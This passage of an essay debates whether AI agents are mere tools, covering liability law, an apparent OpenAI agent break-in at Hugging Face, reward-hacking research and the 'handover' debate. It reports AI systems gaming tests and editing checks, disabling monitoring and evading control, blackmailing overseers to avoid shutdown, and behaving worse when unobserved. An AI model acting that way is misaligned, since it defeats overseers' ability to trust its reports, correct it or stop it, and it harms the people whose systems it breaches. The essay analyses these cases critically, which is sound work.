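Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they wrote that the argument applies "less strongly" to other failures such as accidents. The Hugging Face break-in was closer to an accident, since no outsider was using OpenAI's agents. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. The break-in fits this view rather well, because the same models could not have reached Hugging Face from a network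 with no way out, and a much weaker model would probably not have found the gap in the test environment.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that discussions of how to control AI focus too much on two extremes. One is aligning the model, which leaves safety decisions to the AI while it runs. The other is requiring a person to approve each action, which loses most of the benefit of automation. The approver then starts approving everything without checking, or the company loses out to a less careful rival. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods that engineers already use on other systems, including audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and "least privilege", which means giving a program access only to what its task requires.

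A company could apply these methods to an agent that runs its payroll. It might let the agent pay only people on the staff list, freeze all payments if the total rises by a tenth in a month, and hold each transfer for a day so somebody can cancel it. Nobody would approve individual payments, yet the company could fairly claim to control its payroll. These limits address the worry about one developer with a thousand bots better than Andreessen's answer does, provided they hold when an agent reaches them. Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about control because they expect AI systems will not become meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. If they are wrong about this, their case is much weaker.

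Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned to the subject that September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, taking a position between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They call the events at OpenAI and Anthropic loss-of-control incidents, a phrase Nguyen and colleagues would presumably resist. But the phrase is compatible with holding the makers responsible. A driver who carelessly falls asleep at the wheel loses control of the car and is still liable for the crash.

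### Who owns, configures and profits

Most agents reach the public through more than one company, so saying "the company must answer" doesn't settle which company. Suppose a hotel chain licenses a model and sets it up as a booking agent. A guest asks the agent to move a reservation, and it also cancels a stranger's room.

| Party | What it owns | What it configures | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
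| Developer (the AI company) | The model, and often the right to run it on rented or owned servers | Training, built-in refusals, conditions of testing | Fees for use of the model |
| Deployer (the hotel chain) | The booking system, its accounts and its data | Instructions, tools, permissions, monitoring | Sales, or lower staff costs |
| User (the guest) | Their own accounts and files | The task, and any access they grant | The finished job |

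No single party in this chain owns the whole agent. The developer owns the model, which cannot change a hotel booking until somebody connects it to a booking system, and the hotel owns that system. People still own the AI here, but they own different parts of it, and each owner can blame the others. The developer can say that the hotel should never have given the agent access to every booking. The hotel can say that the model misread a simple request, and both can say that the guest gave the wrong dates.

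Narayanan and Kapoor mention a principle that lawyers use in such disputes, that the "least cost avoider" pays, meaning the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. In this example that is probably the hotel, which could have limited the agent to the guest's own reservation. The answer would change if the model had a fault that no hotel could have detected. It would change again if the hotel had downloaded an open model and retrained it, because the hotel would then have done some of the developer's work.

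The Hugging Face case is much simpler because OpenAI was developer, deployer and user at once. It trained the models, set up the test and gave the agents their task. This makes it easy to hold the owner responsible, but the case is a poor guide to ordinary products, where different people fill the three roles.

### A chatbot's advice on air fares

One of the best-known rulings on who answers for an automated system came from a dispute with Air Canada over a few hundred dollars. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's answer, passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for a refund. Air Canada's actual policy, published on another page of the website, did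 not allow applications after the trip. The chatbot's answer had included a link to that page.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers thought this amounted "in effect" to treating the chatbot as responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The idea that a chatbot might be a separate legal entity, for which the case is famous, comes from his description of the airline's argument. He held that a chatbot is just a part of the website, and that Air Canada is responsible for everything on its website.

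Rivers decided the case under the law of negligent misrepresentation, not on ownership alone. A customer must show that the seller owed them a duty of care and carelessly gave them misleading information, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Barry Sookman's commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the ruling an incremental development of older law on pre-programmed tools.

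The ruling has limited weight. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and Air Canada submitted very little evidence. The airline did not say what kind of chatbot it used, so nobody can tell from the decision whether a language model was involved. The tribunal considered only the deployer, and no outside supplier took part. The chatbot also only gave advice. If an agent had bought the tickets itself, the passenger could have disputed the purchase as well as the information.

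### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, created by the bill AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. In lawsuits over harm that AI allegedly caused, the law bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted".

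It is narrow because the same section preserves the other defences. A defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and how far others were at fault. The original January version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) covered only defendants who developed or used AI and did not list any remaining defences. According to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025), the Senate amended the bill on 2 September to clarify its effect on other defences and evidence.

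The analysis also cites the older rule that the new section supplements. Under that rule, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing "their property or person". AB 316 in effect treats AI as property. A landlord whose garden wall falls on a neighbour's car cannot defend himself by blaming the wall, but he can argue that a surveyor passed it the month before or that the neighbour's own builder had undermined it.

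The statute therefore prevents companies from blaming the machine but lets them blame each other. In the hotel example, the hotel could still present evidence of a fault in the model, and the developer could point to the permissions the hotel had set. The section also covers anyone who "used" the AI, so a guest who became a defendant could not blame the machine either.

Foreseeability is the more important exception for the argument about "rogue" agents. OpenAI's page on the break-in mentions "outcomes that developers may not have anticipated". In a Californian court, section 1714.46 would allow this as an argument about what the company could foresee. The statute therefore does not remove the worry that Nguyen and colleagues raise, because a company that may not argue that the AI acted alone can still argue that nobody foresaw what it would do. But a company weakens that defence each time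 it publicly warns that its agents might do such things.

### The investigations and California's lawsuit

According to Nguyen and colleagues, those looking into the break-in by early November 2026 included a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (which enforces consumer protection and competition law), a coalition of state attorneys general, and the individual attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida.

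California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists the defendants as OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 others whom the state may identify later. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

The state makes two claims. Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting agents into other organisations' systems without authorisation. He also asks the court to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory fouling a town's air. He argues that the potential harm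 from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

Both claims rest on the idea that OpenAI knew the risks. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta also cited the company's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, going back nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Like Nguyen and colleagues, he rejected the story of "rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

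Bonta described the break-in as "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK explains that OpenAI had told his office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The reports show that the break-in was not an isolated failure, but working out how often control fails would also require the number of tests in which nothing went wrong.

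OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the suit singles out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". That answer may hurt OpenAI on foreseeability, since a problem that every major lab has identified is unlikely to have surprised OpenAI. But it also weakens Bonta's explanation, because if careful and careless companies all have the problem, OpenAI's internal culture is probably not the whole cause.

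The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a small sum for OpenAI. A court might instead count violations another way, such as by the number of people the company misled. The court orders Bonta wants would probably matter more because, as Engadget reports, they would force OpenAI to set up monitoring and secure test environments. AB 316 may play little part in the case, because its wording concerns harm "to the plaintiff", which would fit a claim for damages by Hugging Face better than a nuisance suit by the state.

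Other governments are suing OpenAI over its chatbot. Florida sued in June 2026, before the break-in, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the state's claims. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. At least eight states have similar cases against the company, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), with complaints that include dangerous medical advice and harm to children. These cases mostly concern what a chatbot told people, so they will test whether a maker must answer for its chatbot's words more than whether it must answer for an agent's actions.

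### Whether liability keeps owners in control

The main objection to this approach is that liability assigns blame after the harm, and a verdict against an owner does not show that the owner could have prevented it. Rivers found Air Canada careless without hearing how its chatbot worked or what would have made it accurate. Strict liability is even weaker evidence of control, because a defendant must pay however careful it was. Courts have long applied this rule to people who keep wild animals. The owner of an escaped tiger still owns it and must pay for the damage, but he no longer controls it.

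In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro proposes putting advanced AI in the same legal category as blasting with explosives, where strict liability also applies. He grants that his proposal "doesn't soothe angst about existential risk", but thinks it makes sense for AI that does mundane office work and occasionally hacks infrastructure. It would help victims, who would no longer need to prove that a company had done something wrong. A verdict would therefore not show whether the company could have kept control.

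Defenders of liability reply that it gives owners a reason to keep control. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay describes how garment factories, meatpackers and steamboat companies once competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore the cost. They say this kind of competition ends once regulation makes companies bear that cost, and liability is one way to do that.

OpenAI's own report on the break-in supports the reply. The company wrote that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems", quoted in The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info*. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, and an alert helps only if somebody acts on it. But the company has little reason to exaggerate how easily it could have caught the problem, since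 doing so would help anyone who sues it. If OpenAI had expected to pay damages for a break-in, it might have deployed the monitoring sooner.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best modern example is self-driving cars, and it supports relying on regulators more than on courts. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while its more aggressive rival Cruise fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of Cruise's decline to the loss of its licence. Sacks prefers damages after an accident and opposes requiring this kind of official permission, but on this account losing that permission hurt Cruise most.

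Incentives also work only if somebody discovers the harm and the company can pay for it. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, points out that no federal rule requires companies to report incidents with internal models, so a victim who never notices an intrusion will never sue. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a very powerful company could do catastrophic damage before it went out of business. They also concede that an obscure deployer's agent might escape and copy itself, a danger they treat as a misalignment problem.

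The reply also assumes that a company can get control by spending enough on it. Bonta's own complaint contains some of the evidence against that. The Associated Press reports that he cited OpenAI's discovery that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta uses these findings to argue that OpenAI knew the danger and carried on, but they also suggest that the monitoring he wants a court to order may not be enough. A developer that cannot control its agents could still avoid liability by leaving them switched off, as Sacks's rule requires, but it would have a financial reason to do so only if it expected damages to exceed profits.

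## The case that agents pursue aims their owners did not choose

Andreessen and the critics who want AI companies to pay for harm agree that an agent has no purposes of its own. Some of the people who build the most advanced models disagree. They accept that AI is code that companies own, but argue that training can give a system aims that nobody chose. A hammer can hurt someone, but it has no aims. If an agent does, "tool" is the wrong word for it, even if a company clearly owns it.

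The best-known version of this view is *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a conference speech by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025). He compared humanity to a child frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but people who do the same with AI, he said, find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He accused unnamed people of spending huge sums to convince the public that AI is just a tool.

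Clark's main reason is that AI is "more akin to something grown than something made". An automatic process sets the billions of numbers that determine what a model does, and nobody can simply read the model's behaviour off them. He had made a similar point more drily that April, in a passage reposted by Willison (2025) that asked readers to imagine Ford publishing research on the car as an adversary. Asked what this means, Ford says it can't rule out a car deciding to run over crowds of people, and calls this a long-term research challenge. AI developers do publish research like this, while carmakers have none to publish, which is a problem for anyone who calls AI a technology like any other. The comparison also raises the question of whether developers should be selling AI, since most people would tell Ford to stop selling the car.

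Growth by itself proves little about aims. A gardener can't predict where each branch of a tomato plant will go, but the plant has no intentions. Clark also weakens his case when he describes one model's apparent awareness of its situation and adds, "I am sure it is coming to life". Andreessen denies that AI is alive, and Clark's argument doesn't depend on it being alive. Asked after the speech whether it mattered if the systems were truly self-aware, Clark said it made no difference to his fears or his policy ideas, because something too complex to explain or predict frightened him either way.

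### The quarrel with Sacks

Sacks was replying to this essay when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture and said its strategy relied on "fear-mongering". The essay gives his accusation some support. Clark told his audience that there would surely be a public crisis, and that a crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". When a company that sells AI expects a crisis to produce stricter laws, people may suspect that it wants to help write them.

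Clark's demands were fairly mild, though. He wanted the public to force companies, including his own, to share economic data, monitor their products' effects on mental health and children, and publish details about misaligned systems. His chief executive, Amodei, later defended similar rules in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He supports California's and New York's transparency laws and points out that Anthropic pushed to exempt smaller companies. Those exemptions count against the charge that Anthropic wants to overburden start-ups with paperwork, although a start-up that grew large enough would lose its exemption.

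Marginal Revolution's *We Turned the Light On—and the AI Looked Back* (2025) discussed Clark's point that companies are growing systems too complex for them to understand. Two months earlier, the same blog had published "David Sacks is correct". The two posts are compatible, because Sacks was describing how much help the models of 2025 needed and Clark was describing how companies make them. A model could need constant prompting and still have picked up tendencies that its developer never intended.

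### From training to unwanted subgoals

The argument that such tendencies can amount to aims has four steps.

1. Training rewards success. The developer sets a task, a program or a person scores the result, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model so that whatever it did in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. The developer specifies the score and leaves the behaviour open.
2. Success on a long task requires subgoals, which are smaller aims on the way to the main one. An agent moving a shop's website to a new server has to decide to copy the files, find the right password and check the links. Its user wants to avoid listing these steps, so developers reward models that choose them well.
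3. A subgoal can conflict with what the owner wants. Suppose a security check blocks the copying. Turning the check off may be the quickest way to finish, and if the score depends only on whether the new site works, training will reward it.
4. Nothing in the first three steps requires the agent to be alive, to feel anything or to wish anyone harm.

Clark's own example is a program that he and Amodei, then colleagues at OpenAI, trained to play a boat-racing video game and wrote about in 2016. They wanted it to race but rewarded it for scoring points. It learned to score by circling indefinitely over a barrel in the middle of the course, hitting walls and catching fire, and never finished the race. Clark thinks a language model trained on a score that only roughly tracks helpfulness is in the same position.

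Flattery is a good example of this in language models. In the same issue of his newsletter, Clark summarised *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. Where a crowd of human readers had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user in 51% of cases. Participants also rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality. If people prefer flattery, training on their ratings will produce it, even though no developer asked for it. Flattery isn't a subgoal of a long task, so this evidence supports the first step more than the third.

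A more alarming argument starts from the same premises. Money, access and influence help with almost any task, so training on many tasks might teach a model to seek power in general, and a capable enough model would then take it from people. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Greenberg (2025) interviews Nate Soares, one of the best-known pessimists. Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky think a mature AI's preferences are vanishingly unlikely to match human ones, however it is trained. Critics object that the two offer little evidence for this from existing models.

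Amodei shares that complaint in an essay published on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei says the pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof, and he rejects the view that disaster is inevitable "or even probable, from first principles". He thinks they wrongly assume that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models absorb many humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the text they first learn from, and that later training seems to select among these more than it installs a new goal.

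He is still worried because models develop all sorts of strange behaviour, a reason that doesn't depend on power being useful. Some of this behaviour will be coherent and persistent, especially as developers train models for longer tasks, and some of that will be destructive. A model that has read thousands of stories about machines rebelling might start to behave like those machines, or it might conclude that it is in a video game whose goal is to eliminate the other players. These examples are speculative, but his argument requires only one such failure in a powerful system. He says the risk is real but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

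### Which premise each side rejects

Andreessen argues that AI has no goals because it isn't alive. He called the idea that it will develop a mind of its own "a superstitious handwave" in a passage reprinted in AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023). According to the summary of *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), he made a similar argument on a podcast two years later, explaining why AI is "best understood as code".

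Andreessen's critics can grant that AI is code and isn't alive, but they reject the premise that only living things have goals. Evolution keeps whatever helps an animal reproduce, and training keeps whatever helps a model score well. If evolution can produce goal-directed behaviour without anyone intending it, training might too. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from the venture capital firm Point Nine, says that Andreessen's sentence about AI having no goals "because it's not alive" deserves a prize for how many questionable assumptions it contains.

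Andreessen can't easily deny that training rewards success, because that is how companies train models. When he told Thompson that software contains what its engineers design into it, he was in effect rejecting the third step, in which training produces something nobody wanted. The racing boat is a counterexample. He could better reply that the subgoals exist but don't belong to the machine. A satnav that sends a driver down a side street has chosen the street, but it is still serving the driver's wish to reach the airport. This reply fails when the quickest route runs through somebody's garden, because the driver chose to go to the airport but not to go through the garden.

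The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputed Andreessen's conclusion about control and largely set aside the question of life. Futurist Gerd's *Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World"* quotes his 2023 reply, in which he says it is "obviously false" that people completely control any system they build, and that a hacker like Andreessen should know that. Patel pointed out that the scientists who built Chernobyl didn't want a meltdown. A reactor has no goals, so the argument holds even if Andreessen is right about machines and minds. But it also establishes less, because Andreessen never said that control was complete, and if agents fail only in the way reactors do, engineers can study the failures and add safeguards, which is roughly what he recommends.

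### What it means to say that a machine has a goal

The dispute depends partly on what counts as a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed an influential answer based on how people predict behaviour. The practical way to predict a chess computer's next move is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and then look for the best move. Dennett called this method the intentional stance. Predicting the move from the computer's program would be slow, and predicting it from the electrical state of its chips would be hopeless. On his account, a system has goals and beliefs if treating it as though it did predicts its behaviour reliably and better than simpler methods do.

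That condition stops the idea from applying to everything. Saying that a lectern wants to stay in the middle of the stage doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from its weight. Dennett's account doesn't require a thing to be alive or to feel in order to have a goal, so if it is correct, Andreessen's inference fails. We would then have to watch an AI agent to find out whether it has a goal.

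Many philosophers object that talk of an agent's goals is only a convenient description of a process that has none. A sailor may likewise find it useful to call the sea angry and take in sail, though the sea has no temper. Dennett replied that the pattern in the behaviour is real, and that anyone who refused to describe it this way would miss it. The objection may be right about minds, but owners still have reason to prepare for the behaviour that the description predicts.

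Research on the models' internal workings might eventually narrow the disagreement. Amodei reports that Anthropic can identify tens of millions of "features" in Claude's network that correspond to concepts people recognise, and can change the model's behaviour by activating some of them. If researchers could find an internal state that worked like a goal, and could change what the agent pursued by altering it, it would be harder to dismiss the goal as a figure of speech. Finding a feature for a concept such as a bridge or a city falls far short of finding such a state.

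### The agent that edited the test

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders over £50. A programmer has written a test, a small program that places a £60 order and checks that the delivery charge is zero. After a careless change, the shop's software charges £4 and the test fails. The programmer tells a coding agent to make the test pass. The agent changes the expected charge in the test from zero to £4 and reports that everything passes, while customers are still charged for delivery they were promised free.

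There are three ordinary ways to describe what happened, and they lead to different expectations about the agent's next job.

| Description | What to expect next time | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty tool | Errors in no particular direction, many of which leave the test failing | Finding and repairing the fault |
| A badly specified order | The agent uses loopholes that the wording leaves open, but none that it closes | Clearer instructions |
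| An agent's choice | Shortcuts that lead to a pass, including some that the user has forbidden | Locked files, monitoring and different training |

The programmer can tell the two explanations apart by changing her instruction to "Repair the program and leave the tests alone." If the original instruction was the problem, the agent should now repair the program. If the agent is trying to pass the test by any available means, it might leave the test untouched but add a line to the shop's software that waives the charge only for orders of exactly £60. The test passes, but a customer who spends £61 still pays £4. OpenAI's agents seem to have done something similar on a larger scale when they broke into Hugging Face during a hard test.

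METR, which later helped to investigate that break-in, measured this kind of cheating in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). It gave OpenAI's o3 model automatically scored programming and research tasks, then looked for runs in which the model had tampered with the tests or the scoring code, or had obtained the answer that the scorer used. METR found cheating in about 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks and about 30% of runs on a smaller set of AI research tasks. It suggested that the rate might be higher on the research tasks because the model could see the whole scoring program.

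If that explanation is right, it counts against the idea that the agent is a faulty tool, since a random fault shouldn't become 40 times more common when the scoring code is visible. But the research tasks differed in other ways too, so the visible code may not account for the whole difference. METR was also looking for cheating, so it didn't count blunders that lowered the score. And o3 is an old model by the standards of late 2026, so its rates are a poor guide to the agents that companies now sell. Still, 30% is too high a rate to be explained by occasional slips.

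Unclear orders probably explain some of these cases, but METR also found that the model disowned such tactics when asked about them. It could state what users wanted and still act otherwise. The boat could not state what users wanted, so Clark's comparison fails on this point. *Varieties of Doom*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes Nick Bostrom's 2014 remark that an AI may understand "that this is not what we meant". Bostrom's point was that an AI can understand an instruction without being guided by it.

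Claude's behaviour in an experiment at Anthropic is even harder to blame on a loosely worded instruction. Amodei says that the company told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then behaved destructively in other ways. When the company instead told Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help the developers understand their environments, the other bad behaviour stopped. Amodei's explanation is that Claude had decided it was a "bad person" and behaved like one, and that the new instruction let it keep seeing itself as a good one.

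Few people who thought of Claude as a broken tool or a literal-minded servant would have predicted that result. But Amodei gives no rates, and his explanation isn't the only possible one. In the writing that models learn from, people who break one rule often break others, so a model that reproduces those patterns might do the same without having any view of itself. Andreessen could accept this alternative and still call the system code, but he would have to explain how its owners are supposed to foresee what it will do.

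### Whether a bug can be a will

A programmer could say that developers have found an elaborate bug. Software has always done things its makers didn't intend, and people don't conclude that a spreadsheet has aims of its own when it gives a wrong total. This is a strong objection to the word "creature". It also fits the view that companies are responsible, because the developer's training produced the behaviour and the developer can change it.

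The behaviour can be hard to fix even if it is called a bug. Correcting a faulty line in a spreadsheet should make the total right, but if a company locks the test file, the agent may just take a different shortcut. The company can plan for this without believing that the agent has a will.

The objection is stronger against the claim that agents have lasting ambitions. In the shop example, the agent's aim of passing the test may last only as long as the job. Evidence that agents take forbidden shortcuts during a job doesn't show that they carry plans from one job to the next, which is closer to what Andreessen had in mind when he dismissed the idea of machines turning on humanity. Amodei's moderate argument requires some unwanted behaviour to persist, which cheating on tests doesn't establish.

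Amodei's most dramatic evidence is a laboratory exercise in which researchers told Claude that it was about to be shut down. It sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled its shutdown, and models from other major developers often did the same. Critics say that researchers build these scenes to provoke bad behaviour. Amodei replies that a real training process may accidentally contain similar traps that developers will notice only afterwards, and that the cheating experiment used Anthropic's actual training environments. This is a reasonable defence of running such experiments, but it doesn't establish how often an agent in an ordinary office would resort to blackmail.

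He also answers Sacks's hope that competing systems will keep one another in check. People vary enormously, but AI companies use similar training methods, so their models may fail in the same way at the same time. The blackmail results fit this worry, since models from rival companies showed the behaviour.

Testing before release has become a less reliable way to find unwanted aims. During Anthropic's checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. In a separate experiment, researchers altered a model's internal workings so that it behaved as though nobody was evaluating it, and its conduct got worse. A company could therefore approve an agent because of good behaviour that it shows mainly during tests. For this reason, Amodei wants developers to monitor models in use as well, although he notes that Anthropic can do so only where customers allow it.

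Anthropic's other remedy is to choose the aims itself. It trains Claude on a "constitution", a document of values and principles meant to encourage the model to think of itself as an ethical and balanced person. Amodei thought it feasible to train Claude during 2026 so that it "almost never" goes against the document's spirit. Sacks's remark about Frankenstein was aimed at this sort of training. Even if the training works perfectly, the developer will have chosen the values. A hotel that licenses the model, or a guest who uses it to book a room, had no part in that choice, and the agent may sometimes decline their instructions.

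## The proposal to keep AI a tool by choice

Whether an AI system is a tool depends partly on what its makers build around it. A company can put a model behind a chat window, or run the same model in a loop with access to someone's passwords. Some people therefore accept that AI could stop being a tool, and argue that its makers should choose to keep it one. Andreessen thought code could never be anything else, so he saw no such choice to make. Keeping AI a tool could also mean leaving some profitable products unbuilt, which goes further than Sacks's demand that developers keep control of what they sell.

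In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies began to talk this way in public. Later that month, Dario Amodei accused some of them of reciting slogans.

### The quarrel over "handover"

In a lecture at Harvard in October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said the industry had largely accepted that AI would take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He called this a "silent consensus" and urged his audience to reject it. He said people shared it because they thought the change was inevitable, not because they agreed it was good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He later published a version of the lecture in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

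Altman took up the theme in early November. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* reports that he warned on a podcast that people might "intentionally or accidentally" cede the future to far more capable systems and be unable to get it back. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes him as saying that if curing cancer meant having to "lose all agency and control and voice in the future", that was "a terrible sales pitch".

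On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpoge said he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Two days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, cited the proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. He also called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote in a post that TheWrap quotes in *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

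Neither man named Anthropic, but Mills (2026) did in her 25 November report for Axios, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. She cited unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions, who described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

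Saying that AI will take over is different from saying that it should, because an employee can expect this outcome without wanting it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes one such employee, who was building AI at one of the big laboratories. He told her that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed.

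Mills also cited the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box" from an old company slide that a lawsuit had brought to light. Obsolete, a newsletter hostile to the AI companies, gives more of the slide's wording and attributes it to Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. In that version, the slide includes a question about the company's vision for a better world in 5, 10 or 15 years, and the phrase appears in brackets. The phrase could be a summary of the plan or a joke about it.

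### Governing people and completing tasks

Amodei answered the same day in a long post on X, which NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He also said the Axios article, like much of the debate, confused AI that governs people with AI that does particular tasks on its own.

Amodei rejects AI government outright. Defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that a single ruler decides faster and better than a democracy. He doubts this, but thinks that even if it were true, people should never trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He says this argument applies "word for word" to rule by AI.

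He thinks AI that drives a car, designs a cancer drug or writes software from start to finish will often be desirable and will save many lives. But AI that builds its successors with little supervision might improve faster than anyone can control. Automation may also destroy jobs faster than people can adapt, and developers may be unable to trust safety research done by AI. People may also want to do some work themselves.

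The distinction is clear in extreme cases, such as a car that parks itself and governs nobody, but less clear in between. Suppose a town council uses an agent to check that applications for public housing are complete. The agent does this well, so the council has it rank the applicants too, and an official signs the list every Friday. Each addition is only a task, yet the agent now more or less decides who gets a home. The official can overrule it, but only if she has time to read the files. Altman's word "accidentally" fits this kind of handover, and a government could hand over many more decisions in the same way without ever deciding to let AI govern.

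Several of the remarks that Mills quotes against Amodei fall in this middle ground. In February 2026 Amodei told the New York Times that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". That month he also told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be "ordering humans" around. He was talking about research laboratories, where an AI might take over the professor's job of directing graduate students. The Straits Times omits that context, which makes the remark sound like a forecast for society as a whole.

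Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* contains the remark that is hardest to reconcile with his denial. It describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do. But Amodei offered this as one possibility and added that the AI's judgements could derive from human values. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decided worse.

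In his post, Amodei defends only the remark about weapons, on the grounds that Anthropic had refused, at some risk to its future, to let anyone use its existing models for weapons. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is still reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. The blogger thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with everything he knew Amodei had said in public. They may both be right, because a chief executive's stated view can differ from the prevailing view among his colleagues.

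The newsletter Obsolete makes a different objection, which would stand even if Amodei is entirely sincere. It argues that a legitimate democratic process would start by asking whether to build such powerful AI at all, and that Anthropic has already answered that question for everyone. It quotes a CBS interview in which Amodei favoured some form of joint oversight by democratic governments and said it would be "the work of years". He has also written that AI powerful enough to need such oversight could exist as soon as 2027. On that timetable, AI wouldn't be governing people, but it would be outside the control of elected governments.

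### Whether anyone has changed a product

Amodei ended by accusing some AI chief executives of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without "actually doing anything different in their products". He called this "vibes-based commercial and political positioning".

The charge is a little unfair, because his rivals have made some concessions. Wang told his followers that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months to work on safety, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on all laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers and less of it for self-improvement. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for a time in September. But neither the delay nor the pause makes the finished agent do less on its own.

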